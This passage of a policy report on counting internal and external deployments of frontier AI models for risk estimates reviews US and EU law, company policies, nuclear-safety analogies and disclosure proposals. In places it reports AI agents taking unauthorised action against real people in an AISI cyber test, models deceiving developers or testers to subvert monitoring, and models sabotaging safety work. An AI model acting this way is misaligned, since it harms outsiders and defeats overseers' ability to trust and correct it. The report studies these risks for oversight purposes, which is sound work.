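METR accepts that stopping internal use prevents the risks that come from it. A company can shut down its own agents without asking customers, but it can't recover weights once it has published them.

The number of users is a poor guide to how much a model can affect. Stix and colleagues point out that an internal model's users may include other AI systems, and could even consist entirely of them. Ten employees who each direct a hundred agents have a thousand agents working for them. Withdrawing a model also can't undo the work it has already finished. If it has altered a safety experiment, or written faulty code that was used in training its successor, somebody still has to find the damage. METR adds that the trained weights can be stolen even when nobody is running the model.

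Quick withdrawal also requires somebody with the authority to order it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) pieced together the control structure of a generic frontier AI company from published safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws. They found somebody who could temporarily expand a model's deployment before an audit, but nobody who could pause or restrict it. Such a person may well exist, as they acknowledge, and OpenAI has paused staff access. Carlucci and colleagues also questioned whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough, given how fast agents act.

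Even if this objection is right that internal use carries less expected harm per deployment, that only gives the assessor a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe given deployment, not to set the frequency of deployment to zero.

#### Mixing unlike situations spoils the substitute measure

This objection should change how the assessor counts. Core damage is a good stand-in for deaths only if the chance of a serious release, once the core is damaged, is similar across accidents. Even at a single reactor, that chance can be small at full power and high during a shutdown, as the study of the Surry plant below found. A public chatbot and an agent with access to a company's training runs have much less in common than two damaged reactor cores. If both are counted in one total, the average chance of catastrophe depends on the mix. A company could halve its total by dropping many small,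 closely watched internal pilots and hardly change its risk. It could also add a single internal model with sweeping permissions and greatly increase its risk.

It is better to count internal use as a separate class, with its own conditional probability, than to leave it out. Leaving it out would keep the measure simple but move a possibly large risk into the bypass term, which nobody measures. A separate class keeps internal models visible without making released models harder to compare with one another.

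Carlucci and colleagues think quantitative modelling of loss of control fails at every stage, because there is no established way to split the event into steps, no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and tests of what a model is inclined to do are too immature to supply reliable inputs. They also set aside event trees and fault trees because these methods trace accidents to failed parts and assume a recognisable trigger, while people could lose control gradually without any part failing.

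Most of this concerns what happens after a misaligned model is in use, so it counts against the second factor of the formula. The point about immature tests also applies to the first factor. An assessor with access to company records can count how many models ran and for how long, but judging which were misaligned is far less certain, and changing what counts as deployment doesn't make that easier.

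#### Outsiders can't verify the count

Unlike a release, internal use is largely invisible to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that existing rules don't specify what developers should reveal. It proposes disclosures in four categories: what the internal models can do, how the company uses them, which safety measures apply and who governs the process. Some disclosures would go into public system cards and others into confidential reports to regulators.

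Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published control structure. The documents described day-to-day controls such as sandboxes, monitoring and code review in some detail, but gave much less detail on who writes the policies those controls enforce. They did not identify who is responsible for incident reporting, or for the catastrophic risk assessments and quarterly summaries that the law requires. When Carlucci and colleagues could neither confirm nor contradict a requirement using other evidence, they marked it "unknown" and treated it as something developers should disclose.

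An outside assessor can only estimate internal use roughly, with a wide range, so a release-only count will be more precise. But omitting internal use has the same effect on the final figure as entering zero, which is known to be wrong for Anthropic and OpenAI. A range of 5 to 50, with the guesswork marked, would be more useful. The assessor can also publish the release-only figure alongside it, since others can check that part.

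### Rules that apply before a product goes on sale

Other industries also handle dangerous things before they sell them. Stix and colleagues reviewed seven: biological agents and toxins, new chemicals, new pesticides, research reactors, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices. They focused on the first three, where they thought accidents most resembled the AI scenarios in speed, reach and difficulty of repair. Because they chose cases in which a regulator already oversees activity before sale, the review shows that precedents exist but can't show how common they are.

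The American rules on dangerous biological agents apply earliest. A laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before possessing or using certain agents, such as Ebola virus, for any purpose, even if it never intends to sell anything. It must also submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and undergo a security risk assessment. The AI equivalent would be a rule that applied to stored weights, which would go further than even the full-exposure count.

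The rules for new chemicals are closer to the assessor's problem because they distinguish between uses before sale. A manufacturer may make small quantities solely for research and development without giving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the usual notice, but it must assess the health risks and warn anyone who may come into contact with the substance, including its own employees. "Small" means no more than is reasonably necessary for the research. If the manufacturer uses any amount for another commercial purpose, it must give the usual notice.

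Test marketing falls between research and full sale. A manufacturer supplies a limited amount to a limited number of potential customers for a set period, and must persuade the EPA that this will pose no unreasonable risk. Its application must state the maximum quantity, the maximum number of people who will receive the substance and the maximum number exposed to it. It must also explain how the activity differs from both research and full commercial production. Pesticide makers likewise need an experimental use permit before they test an unregistered product, and must supply the results of appropriate earlier tests on its toxicity.

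Under all of these rules, a product can be considered harmful before it goes on sale, but a laboratory sample is treated differently from a product on sale. The chemical rules also offer a workable boundary between tests and internal use. The research exemption ends once a company uses the substance for something other than research. By analogy, an AI model that testers examine in a sandbox is in research, but the same model is in use when it fixes bugs in the company's products, even if the company still calls the work a trial. The analogy fits AI companies less neatly because their research is often also their commercial work. For example, a model that designs experiments for its successor is doing both. The internal-use count includes it because staff rely on the results.

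These licensing rules show that regulators take activity before sale seriously, but they don't provide estimates of how often accidents happen. Nuclear power is a better precedent for estimating accident rates.

### Two reactors outside full-power operation

Reactor risk assessments used to cover only accidents that began at full power. According to *Evaluation of potential severe accidents during low power and shutdown operations*, some early screening studies suggested that the risk at other times was comparatively small, but later studies and operating experience suggested otherwise. In 1989 the NRC began studying this risk in detail at two American plants, Surry and Grand Gulf, which have different types of water-cooled reactor.

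A team from Sandia National Laboratories studied the Grand Gulf nuclear plant during a refuelling outage, in roughly the state operators call cold shutdown. *Observations and insights from low power and shutdown studies* compares the results with full power both per hour and per calendar year, because the two comparisons give different views of the same plant.

Figures from the Surry nuclear plant show why. Chu and Pratt's *Risk Contribution from Low Power and Shutdown of a Pressurized Water Reactor* summarises Brookhaven National Laboratory's study, which screened all the plant's operating states and then examined mid-loop operation in detail. In this state the reactor is off and operators have drained the cooling system until the water stands about halfway up the main pipes, usually for maintenance. The fuel still gives off heat, and there is less water to carry it away. The figures below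 cover faults inside the plant, but not fires, floods or earthquakes.

| | Full power | Mid-loop operation |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency, per 100,000 calendar years | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Core damage frequency, per 100,000 years spent in that state | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Chance that the containment fails or is open, given core damage | Small | High |
| Risk of early deaths off the site | Higher | More than 100 times lower |
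| Long-term radiation dose to the public | Similar | Similar |

Over a calendar year, mid-loop operation contributed about one-eighth as much core damage as full power, mainly because the plant spent only about 7 per cent of the year, or 24 days, in that state. Per unit of time, core damage was nearly twice as likely during mid-loop operation as at full power. Chu and Pratt add the two calendar-year figures to get about 4.5 core-damage accidents per 100,000 years. They can do this because an accident during mid-loop operation is not also an accident at full power.

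Core damage during mid-loop operation also had different consequences. The containment was likely to be open, and in many of the accidents operators failed to close it in time. The short-lived radioactive substances that cause early deaths had mostly decayed by then, but the long-lived ones that cause cancer had not. So including mid-loop operation raised the total core damage frequency by only about 13 per cent but roughly doubled the expected long-term dose to the public. Adding the core damage frequencies and applying the full-power chance of containment failure to the total would have missed most of that increase.

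Risk also varied widely within mid-loop operation. In one of the refuelling states, the estimated rate of core damage was about one per 1,000 years between 13 and 75 hours after shutdown, when the fuel was hottest. After 32 days the rate was about 50 times lower. Chu and Pratt report that the overall estimate could have been ten times too high if they had not divided the period into time windows. Operator error was the main cause of core damage, and few written procedures existed for accidents during shutdown. Their estimates of human error were very uncertain, and the final risk estimates ranged over about a factor of 100. Several findings on fires and floods also depended on Surry's layout of cables and pipes.

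Internal use closely resembles this case in structure. Assessors left out a state because it seemed minor. That state took up less time than normal operation, had fewer procedures, and relied on barriers that people had partly opened to get work done. An AI company that gives a new model wide access to its code is in a somewhat similar position, but nobody has the data to tell whether the rate of trouble per hour is half, twice or ten times that of a released model.

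The comparison to a reactor fails in two ways. First, a reactor is in one state at a time, but a company may use a model internally and sell it at the same time, so an assessor could count one misaligned model twice. Second, a shut-down reactor necessarily cools, but a model doesn't become safer merely because staff have used it for a month. Staff may understand it better by then, but the company may also have given it more permissions, which could make it more dangerous.

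The Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually made the wider scope standard for its most complete work. Its current Level 3 project covers all modes of plant operation and models low power and shutdown separately from full power.

### Which rule for which purpose

The release-only count suits questions about customers, such as how often the public receives a misaligned model. Outsiders can check it, so it is also the fairest basis for comparing companies that disclose different amounts. It is a bad basis for estimating total catastrophe risk, because a company can lower the count by using its most dangerous models only internally.

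An assessor should use the internal-use count for the frequency of misaligned deployment in the two-factor formula. It covers the situations in which a company relies on a model and gives it real access, without treating every experiment as a deployment. Models that are never released count like any others.

The full-exposure count has a narrower purpose, which is to measure how well a company contains models that it is still training and testing. A cyber test that reaches the open internet can harm outsiders just as ordinary work can, so the assessment should include such tests. But tests deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a company may run thousands of them on one model, so they could dominate the main figure if they were included in it. It is better to report them separately, in addition to the internal-use count.

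Internal use needs to be counted separately from release. Compared with a released model, an internal one may have wider permissions and less testing, but also fewer users, closer monitoring and an owner who can switch it off. The first two differences would raise the chance of catastrophe and the others would lower it, and there is no evidence yet on which effect is larger. An assessor who counts internal use separately can give it a wide range for the conditional catastrophe probability and narrow that range as companies disclose more, without changing the estimate for released models. When a model moves from internal use to release, the record should show both periods and mark them as the same model.

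## How laws and company policies draw the line

California requires large AI developers to report to the state on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Whether an assessor who counts internal use as deployment can take the numbers from those reports depends on each law's wording and on what it requires developers to disclose. California and New York define deployment as release and regulate internal use separately. European Union law can be read as either covering internal use or excluding it.

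### California's two rules for one model

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify or copy, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This comes close to counting only release as deployment. Giving a bank early access for practical work would count, but giving access to an outside evaluator would not. Access for contractors who rate the model's answers for the developer probably wouldn't count either.

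The rules on internal use apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.

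The law doesn't define "extensively", a gap that Kwon and Casper single out. Suppose that 20 engineers pilot a new model and each runs 50 agents all week. This would be a small trial by headcount, but it could be among the company's heaviest uses of computing power. A developer could defend either measure in its framework, but it would then have to follow that framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In practice, each company sets its own threshold, so an assessor comparing two companies should first check that they mean the same thing by "extensively". California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several of the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the list doesn't include "deploy" or "extensively".

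For someone counting deployments, the most useful document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Each report includes the release date, so the reports together come close to a release-only count. The main uncertainty is what qualifies as "substantially modified", since each developer explains in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough.

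Developers have to report much less about internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This duty isn't limited to models used "extensively", so even a small pilot could fall within it. But the developer doesn't have to report how many models the assessment covers, when staff began using them or how long they ran. A company that wrote one assessment for ten internal models could apparently send one summary. The summaries are also exempt from public records requests, and only officials who need to know their contents can see them.

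Incident reports come closest to recording misaligned deployments. California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", and the reporting form must ask whether internal use was involved. Most types of incident count only if they involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. No such harm is required when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes this behaviour only in tests designed to provoke it, so a model that deceived its developer during a training run, or in a coding test unrelated to deception, could be reportable. The incident rule therefore covers activity beyond internal use that only the full-exposure count includes.

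From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information on these incidents. An assessor might be able to get the number of incidents from the report, but not the number of internal models in use, so they could not calculate an incident rate.

### New York's stronger regulator

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the amended wording. The act defines "deploy" as California's law does and uses the same phrase about extensive internal use, also without defining it. It differs from California's law in what the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can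 find out.

A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the state. Internal use alone can trigger this duty, since a company that runs an unreleased model in its New York office is operating it there. The statement must name the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people, but it doesn't have to name any models, so the state will have a reliable list of developers but not of the models they run.

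Developers must also send New York summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. Current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it can specify its own. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred.

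Even a quarterly report can arrive after a model's internal-only use has ended. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* cites an estimate by METR that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average in early 2026. If staff started using a model on 5 January and customers received it on 5 March, the internal-only period would end before a summary due at the end of March arrived. Kwon and Casper also point out that neither state defines which changes to an internal system require a new disclosure between summaries. A company may retrain such a system or connect it to new tools at any time, without a release date to mark the change.

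However, New York can share the summaries with other government bodies. California's law provides for sharing incident and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help officials compare what a company told each state, but it would not help outsiders.

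Of the routes open under American law, the New York office's power to make rules looks the most likely to produce a usable denominator. The law allows the office to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to ask each developer how many models its staff use and for how many hours, without a new statute. Its annual reports, which begin in 2028, may include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety.

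Outside checks are also growing. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found no independent verification in either state's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has since launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' frameworks. An Illinois law that takes effect in 2027 adds independent compliance audits. An auditor checking whether a company followed its framework could also count its models, but may not need to. Kwon and Casper also describe a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would let regulators request code and model weights but enforce the rules only against systems released outside the company.

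### Two readings of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system, which is a model together with the interface, tools and other parts that make it usable. The Act applies to systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service in the EU, and to general-purpose models that a provider places on the market there. It does not explicitly mention internal deployment, so whether it covers internal use depends on what counts as placing a model or system on the market or putting a system into service.

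| Words in the Act | Argument that they cover internal use | Argument that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| "Putting into service" | The definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", and a developer does this when it gives a system to its staff there | The Act uses the phrase for systems and not directly for models |
| "Placing on the market" | The definition includes supplying something for use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, and a company's own business is commercial | A company that keeps a model to itself has not put it on a market in any ordinary sense, and the broad reading leaves hardly any difference between the two phrases |

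*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* finds a fairly strong case that the Act covers internal systems and a less direct case that it covers internal models. The argument for models relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which says that a model counts as placed on the market when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service. Staff need an interface to do much with a model's weights, and an agent also needs tools and permissions. Nearly all practical work inside the company would therefore involve such a system and bring the model within the Act.

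The best argument for the narrow reading is in the same recital, under which the duties for models should not apply to a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and if nobody's rights are affected. A developer could plausibly claim this exemption for an agent that sorts meeting notes. The claim would be harder to make for a model that writes the code for the developer's products or helps train the next model it intends to sell. The European Commission's guidelines support the broad reading, because their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes.

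Neither side can rely on Recital 97 alone, because EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them. The articles are less clear than the recital. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer could describe much of its internal use that way.

Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use can also depend on location. A company's staff in the EU may count as "deployers", which the Act defines as anyone who uses a system under their own authority. The Act can also cover a system that runs entirely abroad if people use its output in the EU. It might apply if a developer ran an unreleased model in California and sent the resulting research to colleagues in Paris, but might not if the colleagues were in Tokyo. An assessor should count both uses as deployment, because the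 model would do the same work with the same permissions in either case.

### How much research the exemption covers

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a provider has built specifically for science and uses for that "sole purpose". A general-purpose model that both researchers and product engineers use doesn't qualify, and neither does one that the company trained intending to sell it.

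The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* turns to REACH, the EU regulation on chemicals, which draws a similar contrast. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to a pilot plant or full-scale production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers had deliberately trained with a hidden fault to see whether safety training removes it, but not a model used to improve the company's training methods.

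The analogy may be too strict. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which makes the same case more briefly, accepts that the Commission could include research on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider in the exemption. A developer might then claim the exemption for a very large automated research programme. The drafting also contains another loophole, because Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models. A company could take a general-purpose model that doesn't qualify, build a system around it solely for science, and argue that the system is exempt. The commentary leaves this point open.

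A separate exemption, in Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. If putting into service includes internal use, this exemption ends when staff start relying on the model. The EU would then draw the line close to where the internal-use count does, with most training and testing on one side and practical work on the other. The two would still differ over purely scientific work, which the count includes if staff rely on the results. This match depends on the broad reading, and even supporters of that reading call the question unsettled.

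### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act, and several have signed it. Its safety chapter is worded more plainly than the Act and defines "use" of a model as use by the signatory or anyone else. Signatories promise to go ahead with development, release or use only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. They must assess those risks throughout the model's life, which in the Commission's view begins with the large pre-training run, before any of the three counts starts.

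Signatories must also write a Model Report describing how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and which versions they will sell or use. No other provision in these regimes comes as close to requiring an inventory of internal uses. An EU official with a complete set of Model Reports could establish which released models had been used internally before release and, at least roughly, for what kind of work.

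The Act is harder to apply to models that never go on sale. According to Kwon and Casper, developers owe a detailed Model Report when they place a model on the market, but for internal systems the main document is the company's general safety framework. A model like Anthropic's Model 2 would therefore need its own report only if the broad reading of the Act is right. The Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model, so one report could cover many checkpoints with quite different permissions.

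Some of this vagueness is avoidable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer subject to both the Code and SB 53, ties lighter safety tests to events that can be dated. These events include a doubling of effective computing power, the end of each later training phase, access for new teams, new tools for the model, and the moment before the model starts to run significant internal operations. METR doesn't recommend the draft as an ideal policy. But a developer that logged these events would have most of the dates missing from public inventories, without anyone having to decide what "extensively" means.

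### What companies check before their staff use a model

Companies, like legislators, use the word "deploy" inconsistently. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* quotes two of Anthropic's system cards from 2026. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic "deployed several snapshots" for provisional internal use during late training, but according to the Opus 4.7 card, it used versions of the model internally "before deploying it". An assessor who searched both cards for the word would record internal deployments only for Opus 4.6. Meta's framework avoids the ambiguity by defining internal deployment by who has access, which must be only Meta personnel.

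The 2025 safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contained thresholds for models that could do AI research, the internal use that worries outsiders most. OpenAI's covered systems that could accelerate AI research, including improvements to themselves. Anthropic's covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. Google DeepMind's covered models that could push AI progress well above its historical rate or replace any Google AI team at a comparable cost.

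A company can test for these abilities whether or not the model has customers. But a model can cross a threshold before or after staff start using it, and a model below every threshold can still be misaligned. Policies also change quickly, so an assessor should use the version in force during the period being counted. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports.

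Of the three companies, OpenAI draws the clearest line, with a safety review between research and internal deployment. Anthropic has held back full internal use at least once, but that doesn't show it always does. The table compares what is known about the three companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before or during internal use | Safety review before internal deployment; monitoring of internal use with tools | Limits on permissions; monitoring of samples; staged access in at least one case | Research-ability thresholds in 2025; current rules for internal use **unknown** |
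| Safeguards tied to release | A second safety review; outside evaluations of Astra planned before release, while internal research use was already under way | Broader blocking filters on Fable 5, the generally released version of Mythos 5 | **Unknown** |
| Published reports on unreleased models | Accounts of particular failures and of monitoring | Yes, including Model 1 and Model 2, with some details withheld | A 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, a released model; for unreleased models **unknown** |

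Anthropic's risk reports are the best public source on models that may never be released. They include model names, broad uses and an argument about risk, but not how long each model ran. Counting the named models gives only a minimum. "Unknown" in the last column is not evidence that Google lacks safeguards.

### What companies said in 2025

The Future of Life Institute's survey is a useful baseline because the Institute asked companies directly about internal use. One company said outside safety tests came before "broad internal deployment", and another said they came after. A third had completed only the outside tests for situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), scheming and cyber-offence by that point. The companies' reported testing requirements for internal deployment ranged from no formal requirements to the same effort as for external deployment.

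OpenAI wrote its own answer instead of choosing one of the options. It said that models that had reached or were forecast to reach "Critical", the top level in its Preparedness Framework, would need additional safeguards during development, whether or not the company released them. It added that it had no such models at the time.

Another question covered the safeguards companies required for broad internal use. Two answers included restricting helpful-only models to time-limited access for staff with a research need. One of these also included filters against misuse, and the other included logging all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. No company selected live monitoring with automatic changes to suspicious outputs, or analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity.

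Monitoring has changed the most since companies answered the survey in 2025. The practices OpenAI and Anthropic now describe go well beyond those answers, though they don't quite match the survey's wording. OpenAI's statement about Critical models is also out of date. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities, so its promise of extra safeguards during development now applies to an actual model.

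The companies were describing themselves, and a stated requirement can have gaps in practice, like the one that left an Anthropic employee's agent unlogged. An assessor can use the survey to judge how likely somebody would have been to notice a misaligned model in 2025, but the answers are not measured detection rates.

### Would the proposed disclosures be enough?

A 2026 proposal by Maheshwari and colleagues would give regulators more information through a single type of internal-use risk report that meets the requirements of California, New York and the EU Code. A developer would write a new report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe. Regulators would receive most of the information about insider threats in confidence.

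This improves on a quarterly summary because the start of internal use triggers the report. The report would give the assessor a date, a named model, its safeguards and the remaining risk. But the paper says reporting can generally focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model, which makes sense for managing risk but would leave some models out of a count. Consider a hypothetical developer that uses six configurations in a year: two successive flagship models, a helpful-only version of each, and two small coding models. The flagships would each get a report, the helpful-only versions might qualify as riskier, and the coding models probably wouldn't qualify, so the assessor would learn of two to four of the six.

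How much that matters depends on which models are misaligned. The reports would cover most of what the assessor wants to count if misaligned models are nearly always the most capable ones, but would miss a good part of it if a cheap coding model with wide permissions is just as likely to be misaligned. Nobody has the data to tell which is true, so the assessor should treat the number of reports as a minimum.

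*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* is broader, with usage as one of its four categories. It also weighs the benefits of each kind of disclosure against the risks and considers how to reduce them. This matters because the figures an assessor most needs are commercially sensitive. Disclosing monthly agent-hours for an unreleased model would show competitors how heavily a company relies on it, and disclosing details of weak monitoring could help an intruder.

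To support a count, a disclosure under either proposal would have to include at least the inventory's entries on dates, monthly running and monitoring for every configuration in practical use. It would also have to include the number of times reviewers judged the model misaligned and the definition of misalignment they used.

None of this requires a company to reveal how it trained the model. It could give the regulator exact figures and publish only the order of magnitude, such as "between 10,000 and 100,000 agent-hours", which would still be far better than publishing no figure.

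Until developers disclose such figures, an assessor has to match each source to the count it can support. In the table, a legal duty to manage a risk counts as data only if it also produces a record.

| Regime or policy | Release-only count | Internal-use count | Full-exposure count |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Good: public reports with release dates | Poor: confidential risk summaries, with no required list of models or hours | Serious incidents only |
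| New York, RAISE Act | Good from 2027: public reports with release dates | Poor at first: confidential summaries, though the regulator can ask for more | Serious incidents only |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Good for regulators: a Model Report for each model placed on the market | Fair for released models; for models never released, depends on the broad reading | Poor: risk assessment from pre-training onwards, with no required count of runs |
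| OpenAI's three stages | Matches external deployment | Close to internal deployment, if automated users count | Part of the research stage, with no published count of runs |
| Anthropic's system cards and risk reports | Good: a system card with each release | Fair: names some unreleased models, without running time | Poor: some incidents and monitoring rates |

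## Choosing the unit of deployment and measuring exposure

The number of deployments depends on the unit chosen as well as on which activities qualify as deployment. Suppose staff use three checkpoints of a model, each under five sets of permissions, for a million agent runs in total. That is one deployment if the unit is the model, three if it is the checkpoint, fifteen if it is the combination of checkpoint and permissions, and a million if it is the run. The assessor also has to measure exposure, which is how much the model runs while events are being counted, because a model that runs more has more chances to go wrong.

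Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, make the same point about self-driving cars. Estimating risk requires dividing the number of crashes by the amount of driving that could have led to one. Even then, companies that drive on different roads are hard to compare. Car safety researchers at least agree on miles as a starting point, whereas Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, found 17 different units of attempt in 102 safety evaluations of AI agents, from a single tool call to a minute of elapsed time.

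### What counts as one deployment

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much the unit matters. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times on seven models, and some agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The figures in AISI's *Incident Report* give four answers to the question of how often this happened:

| Unit | Number with unauthorised action | Total |
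|---|---|---|
| Action | 19 | No total given |
| Agent run | 10 | 122 |
| Model | 2 | 7 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 1 |

AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The totals for runs and models also do not show how much the two models involved differed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44. These counts do not settle whether any of this behaviour shows misalignment.

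The broadest unit an assessor can use to count deployments is the model family, meaning all the versions a developer builds under one name. Outsiders can count families easily, but a family may include both a checkpoint that deceived its testers and the corrected one that replaced it. The family counts as one deployment whether staff used the faulty checkpoint, the corrected one or both.

Counting checkpoints comes closer to what the assessor wants to know, because a model's disposition depends largely on its weights. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share weights, count as one deployment. But a checkpoint that answers questions in a chat window counts the same as one that can start training runs. A developer that switches to a slightly retrained checkpoint every week will have 52 deployments a year, although a fault in one week's version would probably remain in the next.

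The inventory counts each combination of a checkpoint, its permissions and its safeguards as one unit. This separates use in the chat window from use in the training cluster, but it does not show that both run on the same weights. If those weights are misaligned, all five configurations that use them are misaligned, and the assessor has counted one fault five times. A company could also change its total just by reorganising its access rules.

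The narrowest unit is a single agent run. Developers often log runs, which are a sensible basis for measuring how often agents misbehave. But a two-minute bug fix and a two-week research project each count as one run, and an agent that starts ten others may count as one run or eleven. Most importantly, every run of a checkpoint uses the same weights, so counting runs overstates how many separate chances the developer had to build a misaligned model.

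The best arrangement is to record use by configuration, count misaligned deployments by checkpoint, and measure running time within each configuration. A misaligned checkpoint used in five configurations then counts as one misaligned deployment, with five entries that show what it could do and how long it ran in each. The assessor should also note which earlier checkpoint each new one came from, because related checkpoints may share faults and this will affect later estimates.

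### When exposure starts and stops

For the internal-use count, exposure starts when someone outside the training and testing teams, or an automated system, first uses the model for practical work. The people who train a model try it out constantly, so it would be hard to say when their practical use began. The first user outside those teams is easier to find in an access log. This date will be too late if the training team has already used the model for practical work, such as coding for the next training run. If the records show such work, the assessor should use the earlier date.

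Exposure ends when the developer has withdrawn access from every person and program and the last running agent has stopped. It can continue after the developer announces that a model has been retired, since agents may still be working through queued jobs. Code that the model wrote may stay in use for years, but this affects the chance of a catastrophe, not how long the model ran.

For the release-only count, the clock starts when the first customer gets access. For the full-exposure count, it starts with the first run in which the model acts through tools, which may be early in training. Models change while they are in use, and the same rules can cover the common cases:

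| What happens | Number of deployments | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot grows into company-wide use | No change | Continues, under a new entry |
| The developer changes permissions or safeguards | No change | Continues, under a new entry |
| The developer retrains the weights and staff use the result | One more, linked to the old one | Starts at zero for the new checkpoint; the old one continues until withdrawal |
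| The developer pauses access | No change | Stops when the last agent stops |
| The developer restores the same weights | No change | Resumes |
| The developer retrains the model before restoring access | One more | Starts at zero |
| Customers get the model while staff keep using it | No change | Runs under two entries at once |

How pauses are treated affects both the number of deployments and the measured exposure. Suppose staff use a model for three weeks, lose access for two because it has misbehaved, and then use the same weights for another five. That is one deployment with eight weeks of exposure. Counting the restoration as a second deployment would penalise the company for pausing. Including the pause would give ten weeks of exposure and make the model look safer, because it could not have done anything during two of those weeks.

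### Danger from a new model and danger from a running one

Some dangers arise once, when a developer starts using a new model, and others build up for as long as the model runs. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the general distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition, as the risk of an asteroid strike grows with every year that nobody can deflect one. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a step risk.

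Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to a series of increasingly capable models. State hazard is the danger per month of operating a model at a given level of capability. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained. Together they give the chance of catastrophe per month:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × capability gained per month) × reduction from safety knowledge

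The last term is a fraction between 0 and 1 that shrinks as safety research progresses. Ignoring that term, a developer that takes twice as long to make the same gains doubles the total from state hazard but leaves the total from step hazard unchanged. If it stops improving its models but keeps running them, only state hazard continues. Gan's numerical scenario assumes that each kind accounts for half of the danger, but nobody has measured the split.

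Gan's hazards are for catastrophe itself, while the two-factor formula splits the same danger into the frequency of misaligned deployment and the probability of catastrophe given such a deployment. The first factor should be measured by counting models, because whether a checkpoint is misaligned is mostly settled by the time staff first use it. The second should be measured by running time, because what a misaligned model manages to do depends on opportunities that accumulate over time, such as a lapse in monitoring or a task with unusual permissions. However, a model that keeps a memory between tasks, or takes instructions from other agents, might become misaligned while it runs, and the assessor would then need running time for the first factor too.

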